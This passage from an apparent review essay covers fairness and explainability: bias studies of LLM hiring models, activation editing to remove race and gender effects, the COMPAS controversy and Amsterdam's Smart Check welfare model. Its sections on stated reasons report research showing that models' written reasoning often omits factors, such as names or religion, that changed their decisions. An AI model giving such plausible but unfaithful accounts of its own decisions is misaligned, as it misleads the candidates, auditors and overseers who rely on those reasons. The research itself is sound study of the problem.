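Deck and colleagues suggest that researchers may have to rethink the stakeholder categories, but later work has mostly kept them. In *Triadic Fusion of Cognitive, Functional, and Causal Dimensions for Explainable LLMs*, Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues (2025) match explanations of language models to four audiences. Developers get word-level attributions and traces of the model's internal workings, while auditors get logs and reproducible justifications. Experts such as doctors get a clear rationale with its uncertainty, and end users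 such as patients get explanations in plain language. But patients are users only when they consult the model themselves, for example through a chatbot at home, and not when their doctor consults it. A designer therefore has to work out people's roles separately for each use of the model.

### Four stages of a hiring tool

The 2024 map starts with problem formulation. When a vendor builds a hiring tool on a bought-in model, most of the training is over before anyone has described the hiring task, and no single organisation can explain the whole system:

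| Stage | In charge | Can explain | Usually cannot explain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pre-training on a huge collection of text | Model company | Where the text came from and what the company removed | How the text affects hiring decisions |
| Later training on examples and feedback, to make the model follow instructions and social norms | Model company | The norms it chose, the training examples, results of general bias tests | How the model treats candidates under a vendor's instructions |
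| Adaptation | Vendor | Its instructions to the model, the job criteria, tests on altered résumés | Why a name changes the result, unless it can inspect the model |
| Use | Employer | How staff use the output, interview rates by group, whom to contact | The training and the vendor's instructions, unless the others disclose them |

A candidate deals only with the employer, the party that knows least about the model. The vendor may still be held legally responsible for the tool. In June 2026, a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, which sells AI screening software, must face class-action claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers.

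Bias can enter at any of these stages. In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) gave 29 models invented candidate profiles for 177 occupations. After later training, models selected women 13% more often than otherwise identical men, Black candidates 8% more often than white ones, and disabled candidates 6% less often than others. A comparison of ten models before and after this training showed that it had increased the advantages for women and Black candidates about fivefold and the penalty for disability two and a half times.

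The increases are less dramatic than they sound because, before later training, the models hardly responded to qualifications either. After it, they gave qualifications 3.4 to 4.5 times as much weight. Relative to qualifications, gender and race came to count for somewhat more and disability for less.

Wang and colleagues looked for a cause in the later training data of Olmo 3, the only model family in their sample with fully open data. The safety data contained 34% fewer examples supporting equality for disabled people than examples supporting gender equality, and 40% fewer than examples supporting racial equality. This imbalance is a plausible cause, but nobody retrained the model on balanced data to test it. For most commercial models, only the company that developed the model could check its training data this way.

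The vendor's tests can also go out of date when the model company releases a new version. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 models about 24,000 pairs of candidate profiles that differed only in the name. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, chose candidates with typically white names 2.1 percentage points more often. GPT-4o-mini, from 2024, favoured typically Black names by 0.6 points, and GPT-5.4-mini, from 2026, showed no significant gap. These models answered with a single word and saw only basic job facts such as title, firm and location. A model can pass a test like this and still be biased when an employer adds more detail.

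### Editing a model's representation of race and gender

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) examined how much such details matter. They took real résumés from information technology workers and changed only the names and pronouns to suggest a Black or white, male or female candidate. They then asked each model whether to interview the candidate. Every prompt included one of four warnings against bias, and the results are averages over the four.

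In the simple version of the task, the warnings seemed to work, and the gaps in interview rates were small. Karvonen and Marks then added the company's name, the job's location and text about company culture from a public careers page, or told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. This produced gaps of up to 12 percentage points, always in favour of Black and female candidates. For example, adding details about Meta widened the gap between Black and white candidates from 2 to 11 points in the open model Mistral Small. Removing Meta's statements about diversity made little difference.

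Asking the models for reasons before they decided did not reliably remove the racial gap. It did so in GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash when the prompt described Meta, but a gap returned when the prompt also demanded a very selective choice.

Karvonen and Marks therefore changed the models from the inside. As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called *activations*. The researchers averaged the activations for texts about Black people and for texts about white people, and treated the difference between the averages as the direction in which the model represents race. They did the same for gender. For one direction, the edit is

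v′ = v − (v · u − b) u

Here v is the list of activations, u is the direction (scaled to length 1), v · u is v's position along that direction, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' average positions. If those averages are 2 and 6, the midpoint is 4, so the edit moves a résumé at position 3 to position 4 and leaves everything else about it unchanged. The researchers applied this edit to every word at every layer of the model.

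After the edit, gaps were typically below 1 point and always below 2.5. The edit also worked when a résumé gave no name but mentioned a historically Black college, even though the researchers had computed the directions from a separate set of invented texts. This is good evidence that the models had inferred race from the college.

The table shows two possible costs, the score on MMLU (a multiple-choice test of general knowledge) and the share of candidates accepted in the realistic setting:

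| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Accepted before | Accepted after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in acceptance mainly to the correction of bias, but that can't fully explain the 13.5-point rise for Gemma 3 12B. If two groups are the same size, raising one group's acceptance rate to match the other's increases the overall rate by half the gap. Even a 12-point gap would add only 6 points, so the edit must have made this model more lenient towards everyone.

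Mistral accepted fewer candidates after the edit. If its 11-point gap comes from the same test as its acceptance rates, it accepted about 45% of Black candidates and 34% of white candidates before the edit, and about 33% of each afterwards. The gap closed because the model rejected more Black candidates, without accepting more white ones. A vendor using this method would have to recheck its cut-off.

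The four questions have fairly clear answers in this case:

- *What kind of explanation?* A direction in the model's activations that represents race or gender.
- *Which fairness goal?* The same decision whatever race or gender a résumé suggests. This is a formal goal, and nobody needs to know who would have done well in the job to measure it. For the same reason, meeting it does not show that the model picks good candidates equally well in every group.
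- *How?* The edit changes the model's computation while it is in use, without anyone having to read an explanation. As with the training penalty based on SHAP, it is doubtful whether this counts as explainable AI, although the researchers did learn how the models represent race and gender.
- *Who benefits?* Candidates whom the model would otherwise have put at a disadvantage, here white and male ones, but only if the edit raises their chances instead of lowering everyone else's.

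The method requires changing the model's activations, so only the model company or a vendor that runs an open model can use it. Karvonen and Marks edited only open models. An employer that buys a finished tool can test it for bias but has to ask someone else to fix it.

Reading activations without changing them seems to be less useful. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) asked an AI agent to predict whether a given edit to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Three tools that describe activations did not improve its predictions over reading the conversation alone. The descriptions usually mentioned both the feature and the behaviour, but hardly ever indicated that one caused the other. Finding "race" in a hiring model's activations would therefore not show that race affected the decision. To find out, the vendor would have to change the résumé or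 the activations and see whether the decision changes.

### Why stated reasons differ from feature attributions

A language model can also write reasons for a decision in ordinary sentences. Researchers call reasoning written before the answer a *chain of thought*. It comes from a different source than a feature attribution does, though it looks like the explanation that applicants and loan officers have wanted.

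Feature attribution methods such as SHAP measure how a model's output responds to its inputs, and similar methods exist for text. In *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE*, Dehghani (2025) repeatedly alters the words of a prompt and weights each word by how much the output shifts.

When a language model gives a reason for its decision, that reason is more output from the same model and is not guaranteed to match what caused the decision. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues distinguish *plausibility*, how convincing an explanation seems to a person, from *faithfulness*, how well it reflects the model's reasoning. Language models can easily produce plausible reasons because they learn from human writing.

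Word-level attributions and a model's stated reasons can each reveal something that the other leaves out. An attribution might give a large weight to a candidate's name without showing what the model associates with that name. A stated reason can connect the candidate's experience to the requirements of the job but omit the name.

Karvonen and Marks searched the written reasoning of models with significant bias for any mention of race or gender, by keyword and with the help of GPT-4o, and found none. They also found none in the reasoning about 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the suggested race or gender. In one pair of résumés, identical except for the name, the reasoning for "Tamika Williams" included praise for 20 years of experience and described her as "interview-worthy despite some format issues", while the reasoning for "Todd Baker" listed the outdated format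 and military background as grounds for rejection.

Some of the 63 decisions may have changed by chance, since a model can give different answers to the same prompt. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026) tested two newer OpenAI models, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, and found no significant average effect of demographic details on their scores or rankings. Changing those details altered the shortlists about as much as running the model again, or less. Chance can't explain Claude 4 Sonnet's gap of 10 to 11 points, but an employer should run unchanged résumés several times before blaming a changed decision on bias. The randomness is a problem for candidates even without bias, because the reasons in a rejection letter may be partly arbitrary.

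### How faithful are stated reasons?

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) searched for unstated influences more systematically. They used one language model to generate features that might matter, such as religion or the tone of an application. They then created versions of each case with and without the feature, and compared seven models' decisions on hiring, loans and university admissions. They counted a feature as an unstated bias if it had a significant effect and the model's reasoning cited it in at most 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

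All seven models showed unstated biases. In the loan task, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. Its reasoning cited religion in only 12.4% of the decisions that changed, and in one pair it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem for one applicant and an acceptable risk for the other. Two Gemma models favoured loan applications written in a formal tone, a bias few people would have thought to test for.

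Models also differ in what they mention. Grok 4.1 Fast brought up one race-related feature in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. This makes Grok easier to monitor but not necessarily fairer, and a mention can also mislead. In loan cases, Grok sometimes noted an applicant's background and called it irrelevant. An auditor would have to change the background to check whether that was true.

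Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, reach a more favourable conclusion. They reasoned that a faithful explanation should help someone predict what the model will do in a similar case. They tested 18 models on 7,000 such cases. Five language models, some of them also among the 18, predicted each decision with and without the original explanation. The measure was the share of possible improvement that the explanation achieved:

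gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, for instance, the gain is 0.09 / 0.30, or 30%. Explanations from all 18 models helped, with gains of 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations helped slightly more than other models' explanations of the same answer, so they seem to contain some information about the model that the others lack.

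Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five predictors got the next case wrong. When the task was predicting people's incomes, such failures were no more common after a change of race, sex or age than after other changes. But in one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car hit four men, citing the principle of not intervening. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to intervene, and the car hit the men in that version too.

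The two sets of results are compatible. Suppose a hiring model decides 1,000 applications mainly on experience, but the candidate's name changes 30 of the decisions. An explanation that cites only experience would predict nearly all the decisions correctly and still hide the discrimination. Stated reasons can therefore give a loan officer or recruiter a useful general idea of how a model decides, but the absence of race from those reasons is not evidence that race played no part.

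Whether a model's written reasoning is faithful may also depend on the task. According to research reviewed in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), the reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to reach the answer. Karvonen and Marks suggest that a model doesn't need it to screen a résumé, because it can decide first and then easily produce a respectable justification. More advanced models are not always more faithful. On a small set of questions about social bias, *Walk the Talk?* (2025) gave GPT-4o the lowest faithfulness score and the older GPT-3.5 the highest.

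### Rewriting one explanation for several audiences

Language models can also put another system's explanation into words. *Who Are You Explaining To?* (Musicco, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns SHAP values from models for diabetes and stroke risk into separate texts for patients, clinicians and data scientists. If a language model does this in one step, it may invent evidence, reverse the direction of an effect or present an attribution as a medical cause.

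To prevent this, the system first records the prediction, the patient's data and the SHAP values on a card that stays the same for every audience. One language model plans the text, a second writes it, and a third checks the text against the card and can send the text back up to twice. In one case, the third model caught a text that listed high blood pressure and gender among the reasons for a patient's positive stroke prediction, although both had pushed the prediction toward negative.

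Language-model judges and surveyed readers compared the system's texts with those from 11 simpler set-ups. The system did best for patients and clinicians, while simpler instructions worked better for data scientists. But preferring a text does not show that readers understood the prediction. A text can also match the SHAP values exactly when the values themselves are misleading, for example when they show only a postcode that stands in for ethnicity.

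Who decides what suits an audience also matters. The texts for patients must not alarm them or give advice on treatment or lifestyle, which is sensible in medicine. A lender that applied the same rules to rejection letters would not tell applicants what they could change or contest, which is the information they most need. It could also use a reassuring tone to discourage complaints. A fixed card makes this easier to detect, because an auditor can check what each audience was told against the same evidence.

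When the language model itself makes the decision, no such card exists unless the vendor measures how each part of the résumé affects the outcome. If a second model only polishes the first one's stated reasons, the letter will read better but be no more faithful to how the decision was made. A vendor could test its letters as Mayne and colleagues tested explanations, by asking readers to predict the tool's decision on a slightly different résumé. If readers rate a friendlier version higher but predict no more accurately, the rewriting has made the letter more persuasive but not more informative.

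## How do the questions work on real systems?

Real cases are less convenient than that of the invented lender, which had one clear error in its records and developers who wanted to find it. Courts in the United States use COMPAS, a commercial tool whose developer kept its calculations secret. Amsterdam built Smart Check, a model for choosing which welfare applications to investigate, and disclosed nearly everything about it.

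### What ProPublica found in COMPAS

In Broward County, Florida, most defendants answer a COMPAS questionnaire when they enter jail. The software scores each defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10, labelled low (1 to 4), medium (5 to 7) or high (8 to 10). Judges use the score when deciding whom to release before trial.

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that these scores were biased against Black defendants. Its *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains the method. The journalists obtained two years of scores through a public records request, matched them with court records, and checked who was charged with a new crime within two years. They counted medium and high scores together as "higher risk" because, according to the developer's guide, supervision agencies pay more attention to both than to low ones.

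| | Black defendants | White defendants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Did not reoffend | 1,795 | 1,488 |
| Of these, rated higher risk | 805 (45%) | 349 (23%) |
| Reoffended | 1,901 | 966 |
| Of these, rated low risk | 532 (28%) | 461 (48%) |
| Rated higher risk | 2,174 | 854 |
| Of these, reoffended | 1,369 (63%) | 505 (59%) |

COMPAS wrongly rated 805 Black defendants as higher risk. At the error rate for white defendants, the number would have been about 421.

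Northpointe, the developer, disputed the analysis by appealing to predictive parity, the requirement that people with the same classification reoffend at equal rates across groups. The rates in the last row of the table, 63% and 59%, roughly meet this requirement. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, researchers outside the company, also objected, concluding in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* that ProPublica had used faulty statistics and had not shown racial bias.

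Both sides' figures can be right because the base rates differ. In these data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. Suppose COMPAS had met predictive parity exactly and had flagged the same share of reoffenders in both groups. By Chouldechova's relation, the false positive rate for Black defendants would still have been 1.6 times the rate for white defendants. The actual ratio was 1.9, so base rates account for much of the gap but not all of it. COMPAS also flagged 72% of Black reoffenders and only 52% of white ones, which widened the gap.

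In *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, Barenstein (2019) found that ProPublica had mistakenly kept some reoffenders in its sample whom its own two-year rule should have excluded. This raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%, so the 63% and 59% in the table are too high. The false positive rate hardly changes when the error is corrected, because it is calculated only from people who did not reoffend. The error therefore affects the figures Northpointe relied on more than it affects those ProPublica relied on.

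A deeper problem is that the data record new charges rather than new crimes. Deck and colleagues note that Black people may be more likely to be arrested for minor offences where there are more police. If so, some of the difference in base rates comes from policing, and a score can satisfy predictive parity by predicting whom the police will arrest.

### What explanations could have done for COMPAS

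Deck and colleagues use COMPAS to illustrate their map of eight fairness goals. They begin with problem formulation, where Northpointe could have compared several fairness criteria before choosing one. It could also have looked at which features predict reoffending. Age and the number of previous crimes predict it best, but both correlate with race, so the company would have had to decide whether using them was fair.

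During data collection and analysis, descriptive statistics could have revealed traces of unequal policing. Northpointe could then have collected features with weaker links to race, or adjusted the data during feature selection. During evaluation, it could have tested for equalized odds as well as predictive parity. (The paper calls predictive parity "equality of error rates", which is loose because the error rates differed.) It could also have shown the results to a focus group.

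This advice about evaluation is the most convincing because it needs only a table like ProPublica's. Northpointe could have published one without disclosing its formula, since error rates by race don't show how the software weighs each answer. But the table would not have settled which criterion the company should choose.

Once a tool is in use, Deck and colleagues suggest telling judges about its strengths, limits and uncertainties. In ProPublica's data, 47.5% of the women whom COMPAS rated high risk reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of the men. Northpointe offered a separate test for women, but Broward County did not use it. A judge who knew about the difference in reoffending rates could treat a woman's high score with more caution. It is uncertain whether judges would do so, and the 2026 parole experiment gives no good evidence that a chart of bias makes decisions fairer.

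The suggestions for defendants are weaker. Deck and colleagues propose explaining which factors raise the score, so that people can lower it through their choices or signal a plan to enter rehabilitation. But a defendant in Broward County gets the score after entering jail, when it is too late to change a criminal record, and nobody can change their age. An explanation would be more useful for contesting the score. ProPublica found wrong names and dates of birth in some of the records it used, so a defendant has reason to check that the record behind the score is theirs.

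Judges got a number and a label. Defendants could rarely find out the basis for their scores, according to Privacy International's *ProPublica analysis finds bias in COMPAS criminal justice risk scoring system*. Northpointe disclosed that its 137 questions covered topics such as education and employment, but declined to share its calculations. The most important explanation was the table of outcomes, which journalists published. It drew researchers' attention to the conflict between fairness criteria, but came too late to help the 805 people in its second row. Courts were still using COMPAS in 2024.

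Deck and colleagues assume a developer that sincerely wants to be fair. Even such a developer could not have used explanations to remove the different base rates or the influence of policing on arrest records. An explanation also could not settle whether a court should detain someone partly because similar people reoffended.

### Amsterdam sets out to be fair

Amsterdam's Smart Check is a better test of the map because the city did want to be fair. Dutch authorities had recently caused a scandal by wrongly accusing nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly because of an algorithm. Amsterdam itself had used a crude scorecard that counted gender, parenthood and neighbourhood as risk factors.

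In June 2025, MIT Technology Review, the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw published a joint investigation of Amsterdam's attempt to create a fair welfare AI. The main article, which the Pulitzer Center also published as *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), dates the start of the project to 2019. Caseworkers were sending suspicious applications to investigators, who could demand bank statements or visit people's homes. More than half of these investigations found nothing wrong. The city wanted a model that would flag fewer people and find errors in a larger share of their applications.

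According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the system's main purpose was to keep people out of debt, since anyone who receives too much in benefits must repay the excess. The city expected to spare up to 125 people from debt collection and to save €2.4 million a year.

The developers chose an *explainable boosting machine*, a model that adds up a separate contribution from each feature, and sometimes from pairs of features. Anyone with access to the model can read exactly how much an applicant's assets or number of past addresses raised her risk score, without approximating it with SHAP. Smart Check used 15 features and sent applications with a score above 0.56 for investigation. The developers left out gender and nationality, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes.

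The training data were less satisfactory. They came from about 3,400 past investigations, so the model could learn any prejudice that had influenced the investigators. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* adds that the city admitted its label, "investigation worthy", was open to subjective interpretation. More than half of the training cases had this label, but caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people.

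### Which wrongly flagged people count?

The city decided to equalise the *false positive share*, the number of wrongly flagged people divided by everyone in the group. It reasoned that a needless investigation is the main harm, and that each group should bear an equal share of it. Lighthouse Reports published these results for the first version of the model:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
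| --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of the whole group (the city's measure) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was harsher on non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures and harsher on Dutch applicants by the last. The city rejected the last measure because it thought the measure was more relevant to the model's efficiency than to its effect on vulnerable groups.

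The city's measure understates the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants who filled in their forms correctly. Among these applicants, those who were not Dutch had a 44% chance of being flagged, compared with 26% for those who were. The figures imply that only about 40% of all non-Dutch applicants had nothing to investigate, compared with 53% of Dutch applicants. Even if the city had cut its measure for non-Dutch applicants to 13.7%, those with correct forms would still have had a 34% chance of being flagged. The city had good reasons for its choice, but the ordinary false positive rate fits its concern for innocent people better.

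### Bias found and corrected before the pilot

In May 2022 the city tested the model on recent applications. Experts reinvestigated the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western one, and men were 14% more likely than women. The city also tested its caseworkers, which organisations rarely do, and found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

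The same month, the City of Amsterdam told its developers in *The Fairness Handbook* (2022) that understandable models are often key to preventing discrimination. Smart Check was about as understandable as a machine-learning model can be, but it was still biased. The developers discovered the bias only by comparing outcomes, because reading the model does not show which features act as proxies.

The developers corrected the disparity by *reweighting* the training data. Applications that deserved investigation counted for less if the applicant had a non-Western nationality and for more if the applicant had a Western one. The developers did the reverse for applications that did not deserve investigation. The model had learned to link non-Western nationality with suspicion through other features, and reweighting weakened that link. Afterwards, both groups had almost the same false positive share.

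The correction substantially widened the gap in the share of flagged people who were wrongly flagged. It also increased the disadvantage of full-time parents, who were already more likely than others to be wrongly flagged. The developers did not try to correct the bias against men. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that the model could still discriminate against people with a combination of traits, such as migrant women.

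### What the welfare recipients' council objected to

In late 2021 the city presented Smart Check to its Participation Council, a committee of up to 15 benefit recipients, advocates and others. The presentation covered the model's purpose, data and features, and the bias analysis done so far. One member, Anke van der Vliet, recalled that members wanted to know "is it to my advantage or disadvantage?", which is much the same as asking who benefits.

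In March 2022 the Council advised the city to stop. The city's research website, openresearch.amsterdam, lists three objections. The Council considered it discriminatory to use features such as year of birth. It thought that processing so much personal data was disproportionate, since only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. It also thought the city's use of algorithms had too little transparency and democratic control.

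The city removed age and some other features but continued with the project. With the explanation, the Council could improve the model but not reject it. By then the city had been working on Smart Check for about two years, so the Council had no say in problem formulation, the stage when it could have questioned the project's purpose. De Zwart later asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to benefits but had not applied.

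More explanation might not have persuaded the Council. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* describes research on what benefit recipients think of AI in welfare decisions. In that research, even a right of appeal raised recipients' trust only slightly and did not change their basic opposition.

### Bias returns in the pilot

In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model. This time flagged applicants could face an investigation. An employee first checked whether a flagged application deserved one, and other staff investigated and made the final decision. The Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the public entry on Smart Check, also mentions training to keep staff from trusting the model too much.

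The bias returned in the opposite direction, with women now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones. Lighthouse Reports also found that the model led to more investigations, but each was about as likely to find something as before.

Investigations probably rose because the model was trained on data in which most cases deserved investigation, which made its cut-off too low for ordinary applicants. The city could have raised the cut-off. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, but chance may have played a part. Suppose the pilot included 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 72 of the men and 88 of the women, which is 22% more. A difference at least that large would occur almost one time in five even if the model treated both sexes alike. The same percentage difference would be less likely to occur by chance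 if more people had been wrongly flagged.

The city's own account is more favourable. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the model seemed to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, while the bias analysis was inconclusive. The performance claim is doubtful because, as Lighthouse Reports notes, the model replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city could not compare the two directly. The journalists' figures also have limits. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* explains that privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so the journalists sent their tests to officials, who ran them and returned totals by group. The city could not fully reproduce some of its earlier results. In both accounts, the city could not rule out discrimination.

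For that reason Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the project in November 2023. De Zwart had advised this earlier that month, arguing that the city had not shown the model to be useful enough to justify the risk. The city council agreed the following April. The project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

### Who learned what about Smart Check

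| Recipient | Explanation | What it changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developers | A readable model, and wrongly flagged people by group | They reweighted the data before the pilot |
| Participation Council | Presentation of the purpose, features and bias analysis | The city dropped age and other features |
| Staff who checked flagged applications | The data behind each label, with training | Unknown |
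| Alderman and city council | Results of the pilot | They ended the project |
| Journalists | Versions of the model, documents and results by group | They confirmed the bias and found more, against parents |
| Flagged applicants | None mentioned in the register | Nothing |

The city followed much of the map but neglected empowering fairness. The Participation Council could represent applicants in general, but it could not tell an individual applicant which of her 15 features had led to an investigation, even though the readable model would have made this easy.

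Public information was also incomplete. City councillors learned of the pilot only in the month it was due to begin. The register entry, last changed in September 2025, lists Smart Check as out of use but does not explain why the city stopped. It still states that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics, and that it assesses applications better than staff do. The pilot did not clearly support either claim.

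There were other problems that no explanation could address. A readable model cannot show whether past investigators labelled people fairly or how it will treat next year's applicants. In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, fairness researcher Hilde Weerts similarly says that people can only really establish discrimination once it has occurred. A pilot is therefore necessary, but it may harm some of the people in it. The Council's main objection was political, because it did not think the city should profile welfare applicants at all.

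After the pilot, the city went back to relying on caseworkers, whom its own test had found biased against women and Dutch nationals. It promised a report on human bias in the welfare process, then postponed it several times. Van der Vliet was not surprised that the old process was discriminatory, and said the Council had always maintained this.
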